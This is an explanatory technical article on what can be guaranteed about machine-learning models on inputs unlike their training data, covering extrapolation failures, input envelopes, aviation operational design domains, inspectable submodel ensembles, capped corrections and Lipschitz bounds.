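# Guaranteeing how a model behaves on inputs its training data never covered

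## What can be promised about inputs unlike the training data

Machine learning produces a function from examples. An engineer collects pairs of inputs and correct outputs, such as retinal photographs and specialists' diagnoses of them. The engineer then picks a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and runs a procedure that changes the parameters until the function's outputs are close to the recorded ones. Neural networks are one such family, with between a few dozen and many billions of parameters. The engineer keeps some examples out of the fitting, and the model's error on these is the test error. A low test error means that the model has done more than memorize its training examples, and for most models it is the main evidence that they work.

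Measured accuracy is evidence mainly about inputs similar to the test examples. Test examples normally come from the same source as the training examples (statisticians say from the same distribution), but a model in use may receive images from a new type of camera, a sensor reading beyond the recorded range, or a sentence nobody has written before. The input space, the set of all possible inputs, can be divided into a covered region, where training examples are dense enough for measured accuracy to be informative, and an uncovered region, which is the rest. A prediction in the uncovered region is an extrapolation. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) makes a similar distinction, noting that flexible methods do very well where the data are dense and that the statistical guarantees behind them typically assume that test inputs follow the training distribution.

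Whether an input counts as familiar depends more on how densely the training data covers the region around it than on whether it lies within the data's outer boundary. An older definition uses the boundary, counting a new input as familiar if it falls inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every example. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that with more than about a hundred input variables, new samples almost never fall inside the hull, even when the model handles them well.

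### Why a low test error does not transfer

Between −π and π, the polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880 differs from the sine curve by about one percent at most. At x = 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is close to 800. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on sine values from the interval. Its error was 0.3% there and 155.9% between π and 3π. An identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x had the same training error and an error of only 0.3% outside the interval. By choosing those inputs, the researchers had supplied the knowledge that the curve repeats. If the true function had been the polynomial, the training data would have looked nearly the same, but the second network's error outside the interval would have been 99.8%.

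The same authors prove a general version. Suppose two candidate processes differ by ε (as a root mean square) over the training window, the measurements carry random noise of size σ, and there are n examples. Then any procedure for telling the two apart, including cross-validation and held-out testing, is right with probability at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ) in the less favorable of the two cases, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 examples, noise of 0.1 and a gap of 0.002, this bound is 54%, barely better than chance. More examples from the window help distinguish any particular pair that differs there, but other pairs agree exactly on the window and differ outside it, so no sample size is enough to distinguish every pair.

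Real networks behave the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The ten differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. On photographs from a camera type absent from the training data, accuracy varied more between networks than it did on the standard test set, by more than the smaller sample would explain. Two of the networks gave almost equally reliable probabilities for each of the four known camera types but differed clearly in reliability on the fifth, so results on the standard test set could not show which of them to prefer.

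Engineers in safety-related industries had worried about this for some time. In 2008 Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann illustrated the problem in *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications* with a plot of points from two classes and a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary between classes. The boundary separates the points acceptably, but in a region with no points the decision flips to the other class, although nothing in the data supports the change. An engineer can see the flip on the plot because there are only two input variables. With many variables there is no such plot, and the authors warn that flips become both more likely and much harder to find. Their remedy was to build the classifier from small models that an expert can inspect completely. They wanted "well-defined" extrapolation, meaning that one can determine exactly what the model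 will decide at every point of the input space, even though some of those decisions may still be wrong.

### Straight lines and rising confidence

The first precise results on how neural networks behave far from their training data concerned ReLU networks. A neural network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step. In a ReLU network, that step (the rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Together, these operations divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region the output follows a single linear formula. Because the input space is infinite, the outermost regions extend forever, and the network keeps applying the same formula throughout each one.

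Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, consider a network trained on x² between −3 and 3. The curve has slope 6 at x = 3, so beyond that point the network roughly follows the line 6x − 9. The error is then x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², which is 9 at x = 6 and 9,409 at x = 100.

A finite number of regions implies that the network's output eventually follows a straight line, but not how soon. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved for very wide two-layer networks that the slope along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. In their experiments, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), including for deeper networks. Straight-line continuation is correct if the true function is linear and the training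 data extend in every direction. When one input variable was constant throughout training, the same networks got even linear functions wrong.

A ReLU classifier can be highly confident on inputs far from its training data, even when its prediction is wrong. The network computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum. The largest probability is the network's confidence. Far out along a ray, every score changes linearly, so the gap between the top score and each of the others keeps growing, and the confidence, 1/(1 + Σ e^(−gap)), tends to 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for almost every direction, regardless of the input's true class, provided that no two classes share the same slopes in an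 outer region.

The researchers also tested the theorem by multiplying images of random noise by a constant until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for networks trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for those trained on house numbers. Special training to be unsure about noise raised the factor for digits to about 3 × 10¹⁵, but it changed nothing for one of the four datasets. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be infinitely far from the data. Yet when the researchers clipped the scaled images back into that range, ordinarily trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them. Time has no such limit, and *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to forecasts of the disease, where, within a few years of the last observation,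 predictions settle into the form they keep far from the data.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) later found that the predictions of image and text models, tested under eight kinds of shift, tended to drift toward a constant close to the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that usually means low confidence. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker internal signals, so fixed terms in the network dominated the output. Rocha and colleagues reconcile this with the earlier finding by noting that the two apply to different networks. Outputs keep changing along a straight line in networks with few inputs, unlimited outputs and no normalization, whereas high-dimensional networks with normalized or limited outputs tend to settle near a constant. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm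 Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, have since proved that a single normalization step bounds the expected output of infinitely wide networks for every input. The drift that Kang and colleagues observed is only a tendency. They found exceptions, including adversarial inputs (those altered to mislead the model), and cannot fully explain when the drift occurs. A plausible constant may even be more dangerous than an obviously absurd number, since it arouses less suspicion.

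### What a guarantee can rest on

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) considers a learner that has labeled examples from one distribution and must classify inputs from another, for which it has only unlabeled examples. Unless the two input distributions are similar, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed, even if the labeling rule is the same for both and some classifier available to the learner does well on both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a numerical version of the result, in which the learner's error can exceed one half with a probability greater than one half.

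Training data alone guarantee nothing about how a model behaves on inputs they don't cover. A guarantee for those inputs requires an added assumption about the world, inspection of the trained model, or a decision not to use the model on them. Inspection can work because the model's parameters are known exactly, so one can compute facts about its outputs without more data.

The most common added assumption is smoothness. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which its output can change per unit of change in its input. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, apply it to the difference between a robot's true motion and the motion that a learned model predicts. If that difference has Lipschitz constant L, then the error at a new input is at most L times the distance to the nearest training example, plus the largest error on the training examples.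 In their illustration, L is 0.1919, no point in the region is further than 0.3633 from an example, and the largest training error is 0.1161, so the error stays below about 0.186 throughout the region. The weakness is that the true function is unknown, so the researchers have to estimate L from samples, and a finite sample can't rule out a sharp jump between its points. Their method needs three such constants, so if each estimate holds with 95% probability, the guarantee for the robot holds with about 86% probability.

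A sound bound is a computed limit that the true value can never exceed, but it may not be useful. If the same L held a hundred units away from the data, the formula would allow an error of 19.3. For a quantity that lies between 0 and 1, such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but excludes nothing. Standard bounds for shifted distributions also become vacuous. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) note in *Into the danger zone* that if each side of a d-dimensional box of inputs grows by a fraction δ, the usual penalty grows like δ√d. With 10,000 input variables, a stretch of one percent already gives a penalty of about 1. They also show that much larger shifts are manageable if the true function is holomorphic, an exceptionally strong form of smoothness that many equations in physics and engineering satisfy. Again, the examples cannot establish whether this condition holds in a given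 case.

Vacuous bounds are also a common problem for inputs that the training data does cover. A generalization bound uses the training error to limit the expected error on unseen data (*Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, 2025), and for large networks such bounds were long vacuous. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models as large as LLaMA2-70B by compressing them. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) cautions that these bounds may not hold for the uncompressed originals. The bounds also apply only to average error on text like the training data, so they do not limit what a model does on a particular strange prompt.

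### Five different promises

Someone who calls a model safe outside its training data is usually making one or more of five promises.

| Promise | Where it applies | What it assumes | What it does not promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output stays within limits | Every input the model can receive | A model whose form enforces the limits, or a sound computation of them | That the output is correct anywhere |
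| The error stays within limits if the true function is smooth | Inputs within a stated distance of the training examples | A valid Lipschitz constant, or a stronger form of smoothness | Anything useful far away, where the bound becomes vacuous |
| A stated property holds over a region | Every input in a region with an exact mathematical description | A specification (a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs) and a sound proof for this particular model | Anything outside the region, or any property that nobody wrote down |
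| The system refuses unfamiliar inputs | The inputs that a detector flags | That the detector's measure of unfamiliarity matches the places where the model fails | That the detector catches every such input, or that the model is right on those it accepts |
| The whole system stays safe whatever the model does | Every possible model output, from a stated set of starting conditions | A correct description of the surrounding system, and a fallback (a simpler, trusted component or action) that works | That the system completes its task, or that the model is any good |

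The first promise, a bounded output, is the easiest to obtain and the easiest to misread. An engineer can secure it for any model by cutting off every output above 10 and below 0, without changing what the model has learned. Rocha and colleagues also fitted x² with a network of sigmoid units, whose individual outputs stay within a fixed range. Outside the training interval, the network's predictions leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, so at x = 100, where the correct value is 10,000, its prediction is wrong by nearly 10,000. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a network that sets a robot arm's voltages from camera images and receives an image brighter than any in its training data. A voltage limit prevents a violent jerk, but the arm can still move smoothly into a nearby object while staying well within that limit.

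## Describing the region the data covers

Before engineers can keep a model within the region its data covers, they have to specify where that region ends. They do this with an input envelope, an explicit, checkable description of the inputs on which people may use the model. Courrieu proposed several such descriptions for neural networks in 1994, under the name "domain of validity". *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to the design and operation of industrial processes.

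An envelope by itself guarantees only that every input gets a definite yes or no. Whether a yes means the model is accurate depends on how closely the envelope follows the data.

### Ranges, hulls and neighborhoods

The simplest common envelope records the smallest and largest value of each input variable. For four training examples at (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), both variables run from 0 to 3, so the envelope is a square of area 9. Checking whether an input lies inside takes only two comparisons per variable, but the envelope treats the variables as independent. In these examples they tend to rise together, yet the square includes the corner (3, 0), which combines the highest value of one with the lowest value of the other. Schweidtmann and colleagues note that ranges work well when simulations can supply data for any combination of inputs, whereas records from industrial plants usually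 do not fill the whole box defined by those ranges.

The convex hull cuts off the empty corners. In the example it is a narrow diamond of area 3, and (3, 0) lies outside it. With many variables the hull can have far too many faces to list, but testing a single input takes only a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves reliably. For examples x₁, …, x_N and a new input q, the program looks for weights λ₁, …, λ_N that satisfy

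λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i,  Σλᵢ = 1,  Σλᵢxᵢ = q.

If such weights exist, q is a weighted average of the examples and lies in the hull. For q = (3, 0), the second coordinate requires 2λ₂ + λ₃ + 3λ₄ = 0, so the last three weights must be zero. The first weight is then 1 and the average is (0, 0), not q, so no solution exists. The program needs one weight per example, which makes it slow for large datasets.

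Schweidtmann and colleagues point out that a model can be invalid even inside the hull, because the hull also covers holes in the data, gaps between clusters, and the hollow side of any curved shape. A union of neighborhoods avoids this by accepting an input only if some training example lies within a distance r. This limit on distance also fits the Lipschitz bound from the previous section. The engineer has to choose both r and the units, since recording a length in meters instead of kilometers changes which inputs count as close.

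A density threshold replaces the fixed radius with a smooth bump around each example, adds up the bumps, and accepts an input if the total is high enough. An input near several examples can then be accepted even if no single example would be enough. The one-class support vector machine, a classifier trained only on acceptable inputs, works similarly, but it keeps only the bumps of examples on or outside the boundary and gives each a weight. One of its settings lets it leave up to a chosen share of the training examples outside the boundary, so a few faulty records need not enlarge the accepted region.

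| Envelope | Accepts an input if | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (3.2, 3.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range per variable | Each value lies between 0 and 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Convex hull | It is a weighted average of the examples | No | Yes | No |
| Union of neighborhoods | Some example lies within 0.5 | No | No | Yes |
| Density threshold | The sum of e^(−distance²) over the examples is at least 0.9 | No | Yes | Yes |

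No two of these envelopes agree on all three inputs. The four examples aren't enough to determine which envelope is right, because that depends on how quickly the true function changes between the examples.

When there are too many variables to plot, persistent homology can help find holes in the data. It connects every pair of examples within a distance ε of each other, fills in each triangle whose corners are all connected, and repeats this as ε grows. Clusters merge, and loops appear and later fill in. For four examples at the corners of a square with side 1, a loop appears at ε = 1, when the sides connect, and disappears at about 1.41, when the diagonals do. A loop that survives over a long range of ε suggests a real hole rather than the ordinary spacing of the data.

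Schweidtmann and colleagues run this check first. If it finds holes or separate clusters, they train a one-class support vector machine. Otherwise they use the hull. But the check can't confirm that the hull is adequate. One of their datasets is banana-shaped, with no hole and only one cluster, so the check could not distinguish it from a filled box.

They compared the two envelopes, the hull and the support vector machine, on eight two-variable datasets. For each dataset they trained a small network to imitate a known function, then had an optimizer find the input with the lowest predicted value inside each envelope. This is a severe test, because an optimizer moves toward low predictions even where they are low by mistake. On the banana-shaped dataset, the prediction at the chosen point was wrong by 8.52 with the hull and by 0.11 with the support vector machine. Even on a filled box the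 errors were 2.14 and 0.07, because noisy outliers had stretched the hull. For three of the eight shapes, the choice of envelope made almost no difference.

The researchers also applied the procedure to a sulfur recovery unit, the part of an oil refinery that removes sulfur from waste gas. The data had 20 input variables, and the check found several long-lived holes and a separate cluster. Since they had no physical model of the plant, they could not test how well a controller restricted to the envelope would run it.

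### Using the outputs as well

The region can also depend on the model's predictions. Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, take the convex hull of the training inputs paired with their recorded outputs. A new input passes only if a single weighted average of these pairs matches both the input and the model's prediction for it. This excludes some inputs that lie inside the hull of the training inputs alone but whose predictions don't fit the recorded pairs.

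Their illustration uses the curve (x − 1.75)², observed at x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. A straight line fitted to these four points is roughly 0.5x − 0.41. The ordinary hull is the interval from 1 to 3, and the line's lowest value there is 0.09, at x = 1, where the true value is 0.56. The extended hull is the quadrilateral whose corners are the four observed points. The line does not enter it until x = 1.375, where the prediction is 0.28 and the true value is 0.14, so the error falls from 0.47 to 0.14. However, the predicted minimum is now further from the true minimum of 0.

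In 37,800 experiments on seven test functions, the extended hull gave a smaller prediction error at the chosen point than the ordinary hull more than 60% of the time, although the most common difference between the two errors was zero. The method adds no information about the true function between observations, so a plausible but wrong prediction still passes.

### When there are many variables

Dividing each variable's range into ten bins and counting the examples in every combination is a practical check of coverage only when there are few variables. Five variables give 10⁵ cells, so a million examples could put ten in each. Twenty variables give 10²⁰ cells, and a million examples could fill at most one cell in 10¹⁴. A language model has even more possible prompts. The number of examples needed depends on how many independent ways the data vary, which can be fewer than the number of variables.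 The sulfur plant had 20 variables and about 9,000 training examples, but its inputs were only five gas and air flows, each taken at four points in time, so most combinations of bins would rarely or never occur.

The hull has a similar problem in high dimensions. If fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d examples are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the chance that a new point falls inside their hull tends to zero as d grows. At d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion examples. Balestriero and colleagues found that the problem remains even when the data lie on a simple curve, as long as the curve bends through many dimensions. They also tested whether the hull works better on a network's internal signals than on pixels, using random selections from the 512 signals that an image network produces for each image. With ten signals, at least 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the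 training images in each of three datasets. With thirty, the share was between 0 and 14%. They concluded that, by the hull definition, models nearly always extrapolate in their internal signals too.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that the hull should be computed from a more compact description of those signals. He trained classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs, then trained a second network to compress the 128 signals in the last hidden layer and reconstruct them. Compressing the signals to eight numbers, and sometimes four, preserved the classifier's accuracy. Nearly all test images lay inside the training hull in these compressed coordinates.

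This result does not contradict the earlier one, because the two hulls are in different spaces. Compression can also create the appearance of interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues used eight common compression methods to reduce the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. No corner of the cube lies in the hull of the others, but the resulting pictures did not show this.

Bonnasse-Gahot's second finding is more useful for drawing an envelope. When the images were compressed to 16 coordinates, only about half of the test images lay inside the hull, so he could test whether hull membership or distance to the nearest training example better predicted error. Distance did, since images far from any example were more often misclassified even inside the hull, and close ones were usually classified correctly even outside it. Distance also helps explain a result in *Deep Learning Generalization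 and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), where test photographs lay outside the training hull, but not far outside relative to its size.

With many variables, neighborhoods or densities describe the region the data covers better than hulls do, and it may be better to measure them in the network's internal activations than in raw pixels. But a network that has learned to ignore color produces the same activations for an object in an impossible color as for the same object in a familiar color, so no boundary defined on those activations can separate the two.

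### The envelope as an engineering document

Safety engineers usually start with the conditions in which a system will work before turning to the data. The operational design domain specifies these conditions, such as weather, lighting, road type and speed. It describes the world around the system, whereas an input envelope describes the inputs that reach the model. A camera-based model receives pixels, so the system can check a limit on fog only if something measures the fog.

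In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) use a self-parking car as an example. They start with a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object. Using a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to cause the hazard, they trace it back to conditions such as poor light, fog or a wet surface. They then give each condition a unit and boundaries. Fog, for instance, has five levels, from visibility above 1,610 meters to visibility below 60 meters.

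They also refine the boundaries automatically from simulated drives, but someone should check the resulting rules because they can contradict each other. For the same range of light, fog and sun angle, one printed rule excludes every speed above 43.79 km/h, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if less than 1.84 cm of rain falls an hour. Under these rules, a car going 60 km/h on a dry day in those conditions is both outside and inside its domain.

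Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, gave a first rigorous account of such domains for aviation. Three years later, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derived a domain entirely from recorded operating states. Their method is a density envelope with fixed rules for its settings:

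1. Set aside some of the acceptable records for calibration, and merge those of the rest that differ by less than the recording equipment can resolve.
2. Place a bell-shaped bump αᵢ(x), with height 1, on each remaining record. Its width depends on the distance to the nearest other record, and isolated records get narrower bumps.
3. Combine the bumps into one score, α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)). Two bumps that each contribute 0.5 give 0.75.
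4. If there are records known to lie outside the domain, narrow the bumps that reach them until every such record scores below a chosen limit.
5. Set the acceptance threshold with the calibration records, so that a new acceptable input falls below it with at most a chosen probability, such as 10%.

The last step gives a statistical guarantee, but it assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the calibration records. The researchers tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain they knew. More than 99% of the test inputs that the envelope accepted were in the true domain. But with the threshold set for 10% false rejections, the envelope rejected 41% of the legitimate test inputs for the vertical part and 54% for the horizontal part. Half of the test inputs came from across the permitted ranges, and the recorded flights did not cover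 large parts of the domain.

In another test, the researchers declared one region off limits. The convex hull still included 54.7% of held-out points from that region. The new method included 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was also given examples of forbidden points. The method is less reliable when data are sparse. On a five-variable benchmark, the derived and true domains overlapped by at most 3% at a fixed threshold with the standard width rule, and by up to 59% with another rule.

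Christensen and colleagues note that the envelope marks where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. It would include a dangerous maneuver if pilots performed it often. The researchers therefore treat the envelope as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case, alongside limits that experts set.

### What aviation guidance asks of the data

Aviation has gone further than most industries in asking for evidence of coverage. In a concept paper on machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to define the operational design domain. They must also show that their data are representative and that their verification is complete across all of the domain's dimensions, with no safety gaps inside the domain.

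Data are representative if conditions appear in them about as often as in service, and complete if they cover the whole domain, including its rare parts. Representative data can be incomplete. If one flight in 10,000 meets a certain kind of icing, a representative sample of 5,000 flights has a 61% chance of containing no such flight. A developer can add icing flights, but icing is then more common in the sample than in service, so average accuracy on the sample no longer estimates accuracy in service.

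*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not prescribe tools or processes for meeting its objectives. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* helps somewhat by offering a grid for choosing among methods that assess completeness and representativeness. The 20-variable case above has 10²⁰ cells, which is too many to cover. Covering every pair of variables is feasible, because 190 pairs with 100 cells each make 19,000 cells, but gaps that involve three or more variables can remain.

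The rules are still developing. EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until August 12, 2026. It adds coverage of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and of advanced automation that may run with no person present. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains.

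The industry standard is also late. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it jointly, as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of December 31.

### Errors that show the envelope is wrong

When a model makes a large error on an input that the envelope accepted, engineers can check the distance from that input to the nearest training examples. If the distance is large compared with the usual spacing of the data, the envelope has a gap inside it. The optimizer's error of 8.52 on the banana came from such a gap. Engineers can also look for gaps before they cause errors, by drawing random points inside the envelope and measuring how far each one is from its nearest example. They can then collect data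 in any gap they find or exclude it from the envelope.

An error close to many training examples is more worrying. The model may fit badly there, or the recorded outputs may be noisy. But if the model predicted those neighboring examples well, the likely cause is a variable that nobody recorded. For instance, if the catalyst in the sulfur plant aged, the same 20 readings would correspond to a different mixture of gases. Every envelope in this section would still accept those readings because they resemble the training data. The eye-disease networks that D'Amour and colleagues tested faced a similar change when photographs came from a new type of camera. An envelope based on brightness and resolution could accept those photographs if nobody had listed the camera type as a variable.

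A missing variable sometimes leaves traces in the training data. Two records that are 0.01 apart, with recorded outputs that differ by 5, imply a rate of change of at least 500. If engineers had estimated a Lipschitz constant of 10, then a measurement is wrong, the true function has a sudden jump, or the records differ in some way that the dataset doesn't include. A missing variable that stayed constant throughout data collection leaves no such trace, and a run-time detector that monitors only the recorded inputs can't find it either. Operators then learn of the problem only if they keep comparing predictions with actual outcomes. Hazard analysis might find the variable earlier, because it starts from the ways the system could cause harm, including those that involve variables nobody has measured.

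## Choosing a model whose output can be bounded everywhere

An input envelope restricts where people use a model but doesn't change the model. Engineers can also choose a model whose output they can determine or bound at every input, including inputs the training data didn't cover. The most direct way is to keep the model small enough to inspect in full.

### Local models that an expert can inspect

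Nusser and colleagues at Siemens developed an inspectable classifier made of simple local models. Each local model uses only two or three of the input variables, so an expert can plot it completely. The method separates two classes, and the engineer picks one to protect. No local model may misclassify any training example of the protected class.

Which class to protect depends on which error does more harm. Nusser (2009), in *Robust Learning in Safety-Related Domains*, applied the method to airbags. An airbag that opens without a collision can injure the driver or cause an accident. Lugner (2025), who studied systems that trigger restraints before an unavoidable crash, considers it crucial to avoid false activations completely. An engineer with that priority would protect the class "do not fire".

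The algorithm has five steps:

1. Take every pair (or triple) of input variables and project the data onto it, ignoring all other variables.
2. Train a submodel on each projection, on condition that it classifies every protected example correctly. Keep the submodel that makes the fewest errors on the other class.
3. Remove the examples of the other class that this submodel recognized. Pass on the ones it missed, together with all the protected examples.
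4. Repeat until a new submodel recognizes nothing further.
5. To classify a new input, run all the submodels and combine their answers. If the protected class is 0 and the other class is 1, take the maximum, so that a single answer of 1 is enough.

No submodel outputs 1 for a protected training example, so the maximum can't either.

The researchers demonstrated this on Cubes, an artificial dataset with three variables. Class 0, which they protected, is a cluster of 100 points around the origin. Class 1 has 150 points in three clusters, one centered at distance 1 along each axis. The first submodel used variables 1 and 2 and missed 53 points of class 1. Most of these were probably in the cluster on the third axis, which overlaps class 0 when variable 3 is ignored. Adding a second submodel, which used variables 2 and 3, left only 4 points of class 1 misclassified.

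The classifier outputs 1 wherever at least one submodel does, so an expert who has checked both submodels' plots has checked every decision it can make. Some of those decisions may still be odd. For example, if the first submodel outputs 1 at some point of its plot, the classifier outputs 1 there whether variable 3 is zero or a million. The guarantee that the classifier never misclassifies the protected class covers only the training examples. For new inputs, avoiding such errors depends on how well the expert judges the plots.

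The method fails when the classes overlap in every projection. When the researchers protected class 1 instead, two-variable submodels could not solve Cubes. In each projection one cluster of class 1 overlaps class 0, so a submodel that has to get class 1 right must misclassify nearly all of class 0. To construct extra variables, the researchers train a small neural network in which each hidden unit receives only two inputs, then keep the units whose outputs correlate best with the class. Each of these becomes a new variable of the form tanh(w₁xᵢ + w₂xⱼ + b). For Cubes, they built one from variables 2 and 3 and plotted it against variable 1. A single submodel on that plot misclassified only 4 points of class 0. The expert then has two plots to inspect, one of the submodel and one of the new variable.

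With more than two classes, separate two-class models can contradict each other. *Verifiable Ensembles of Low-Dimensional Submodels for Multi-class Problems with Imbalanced Misclassification Costs* (Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann, 2009) avoids this by ranking the classes by how serious it is to misclassify them.

The Siemens team reported a successful deployment in automotive safety electronics. They also accept that more complex models usually fit the available data better. A rule that depends on many variables at once would need more constructed variables than anyone could inspect.

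### A trusted formula with a capped correction

Many tasks call for a number, such as the torque at a robot's joint, and a few variables at a time may not predict it well. Otte (2013), in *Learning Regression Models with Guaranteed Error Bounds*, splits the model into a short formula a(x), which an expert can verify, and a more flexible correction r(x), which nobody can. The output is

f(x) = a(x) + max(min(r(x), γ), −γ),

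so the correction can never move the output by more than γ in either direction.

Otte found the formula by symbolic regression, which searches combinations of arithmetic operations and functions such as the sine for an equation that fits the data. The correction is a Gaussian process, which here is a sum of smooth bumps of different heights, each centered on one of 4,000 training examples. He tested the combination by predicting the torque of one joint in a robot arm from 21 measurements. Torques in the training data range from −108.5 to 107.7. The errors below are mean squared errors divided by the variance of the true torques, so a model that always predicted the average would score about 1.

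| Model | Test error |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.062 |
| Correction capped at ±5 | 0.0222 |
| Correction capped at ±10 | 0.0132 |
| Correction capped at ±15 | 0.0109 |
| Correction without a cap | 0.0099 |

A cap of ±5, less than a twentieth of the largest torque, removes almost two thirds of the formula's error but leaves more than twice the error of the uncapped model. A cap of ±15 leaves only about 10% more error than the uncapped model, but its guarantee is three times looser.

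Despite the paper's title, the cap only limits how far the output can be from the formula, which may be far from the truth. If the formula is wrong by 30 somewhere, a model with a cap of 5 is wrong there by at least 25. The formula is also unbounded. One of its 11 terms is 25.31 times the fifteenth input, measured in standard deviations. If that input reaches 10 while all the others are 0, the formula gives 253.1, more than twice any torque in the data. "Verified" therefore has to mean that an expert has confirmed the formula over the entire range of inputs the robot might meet.

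Far from every training example, the bumps fade to zero, so the model returns to the formula even without the cap. The cap matters more at intermediate distances, such as in gaps between clusters, where a few tall bumps can still add up to a large correction that the data doesn't support.

### Bounds from a known rate of change

To bound the distance from the true value, one needs an assumption about the true function. Suppose its Lipschitz constant is L and the training outputs are exact. A training example with output yᵢ, at distance dᵢ from a new input x, then limits the true value f(x) to between yᵢ − L·dᵢ and yᵢ + L·dᵢ. Every example sets such limits, and all of them hold at once, so

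max (yᵢ − L·dᵢ) ≤ f(x) ≤ min (yᵢ + L·dᵢ),

where the maximum and minimum run over all the examples. This is called Lipschitz interpolation.

Suppose pumps can fill or drain a tank by at most 2 liters per minute, so L = 2. A gauge showed 0 liters at the start and 1 liter after one minute. At half a minute, the first reading limits the level to between −1 and 1 liters and the second to between 0 and 2, so the true level was between 0 and 1. At minute 3, the first reading gives −6 to 6 and the second gives −3 to 5, so both together give −3 to 5. An engineer can tighten this to between 0 and 5 because a tank can't hold a negative amount. At minute 60, the formula gives −117 to 119.

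No method can narrow these intervals without further knowledge, because for every value inside them, some function with the same rate limit takes that value and matches both readings. An engineer who wants a single prediction can use the midpoint, which is wrong by at most half the interval's width. For the formula's intervals, the largest possible error is then 0.5 liters at half a minute and 4 liters at minute 3. The engineer can instead keep a neural network and clip its output to the interval. If L is valid, clipping never moves a prediction further from the truth. Computing the interval takes time, however, because a simple program has to measure the distance to every example.

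If the gauge can be wrong by up to e, each limit has to move outward by e. With many input variables, most inputs are far from every example, which makes the intervals wide.

Data can show that a value of L is too small, but never that it is large enough. The two readings rule out every L below 1, since the level rose by 1 liter in one minute. They can't show that 2 is large enough, because the function x + sin(1000πx) also passes through (0, 0) and (1, 1), and its slope exceeds 3,000 in places. A third reading would rule out only some such functions.

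In the example, the limit of 2 comes from the pumps' rating, which is much better evidence than any number of gauge readings. But if someone later installs a larger pump, the intervals will be wrong, and checking them against the old data won't expose the error.

### What one normalization layer guarantees

Engineers who don't know the rate of change can still choose a network design that prevents enormous outputs. ReLU networks don't prevent them, because their output continues along straight lines. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's signals from each signal and divides the result by their standard deviation. The signals (1, 2, 3) and (1000, 2000, 3000) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the size of the original signals doesn't affect the layers that follow.

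Ziomek and colleagues proved their theorem with the neural tangent kernel, written Θ(x, x′). It is the inner product of two gradients, those of the network's output at x and at x′ with respect to all the parameters, and it measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output at x. As the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops changing during training. The expected output of the fully trained network, averaged over random starting parameters, is then

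E[f(x)] = Σ αᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training examples and the weights αᵢ don't depend on x. The expected output can therefore grow without limit only if the kernel does.

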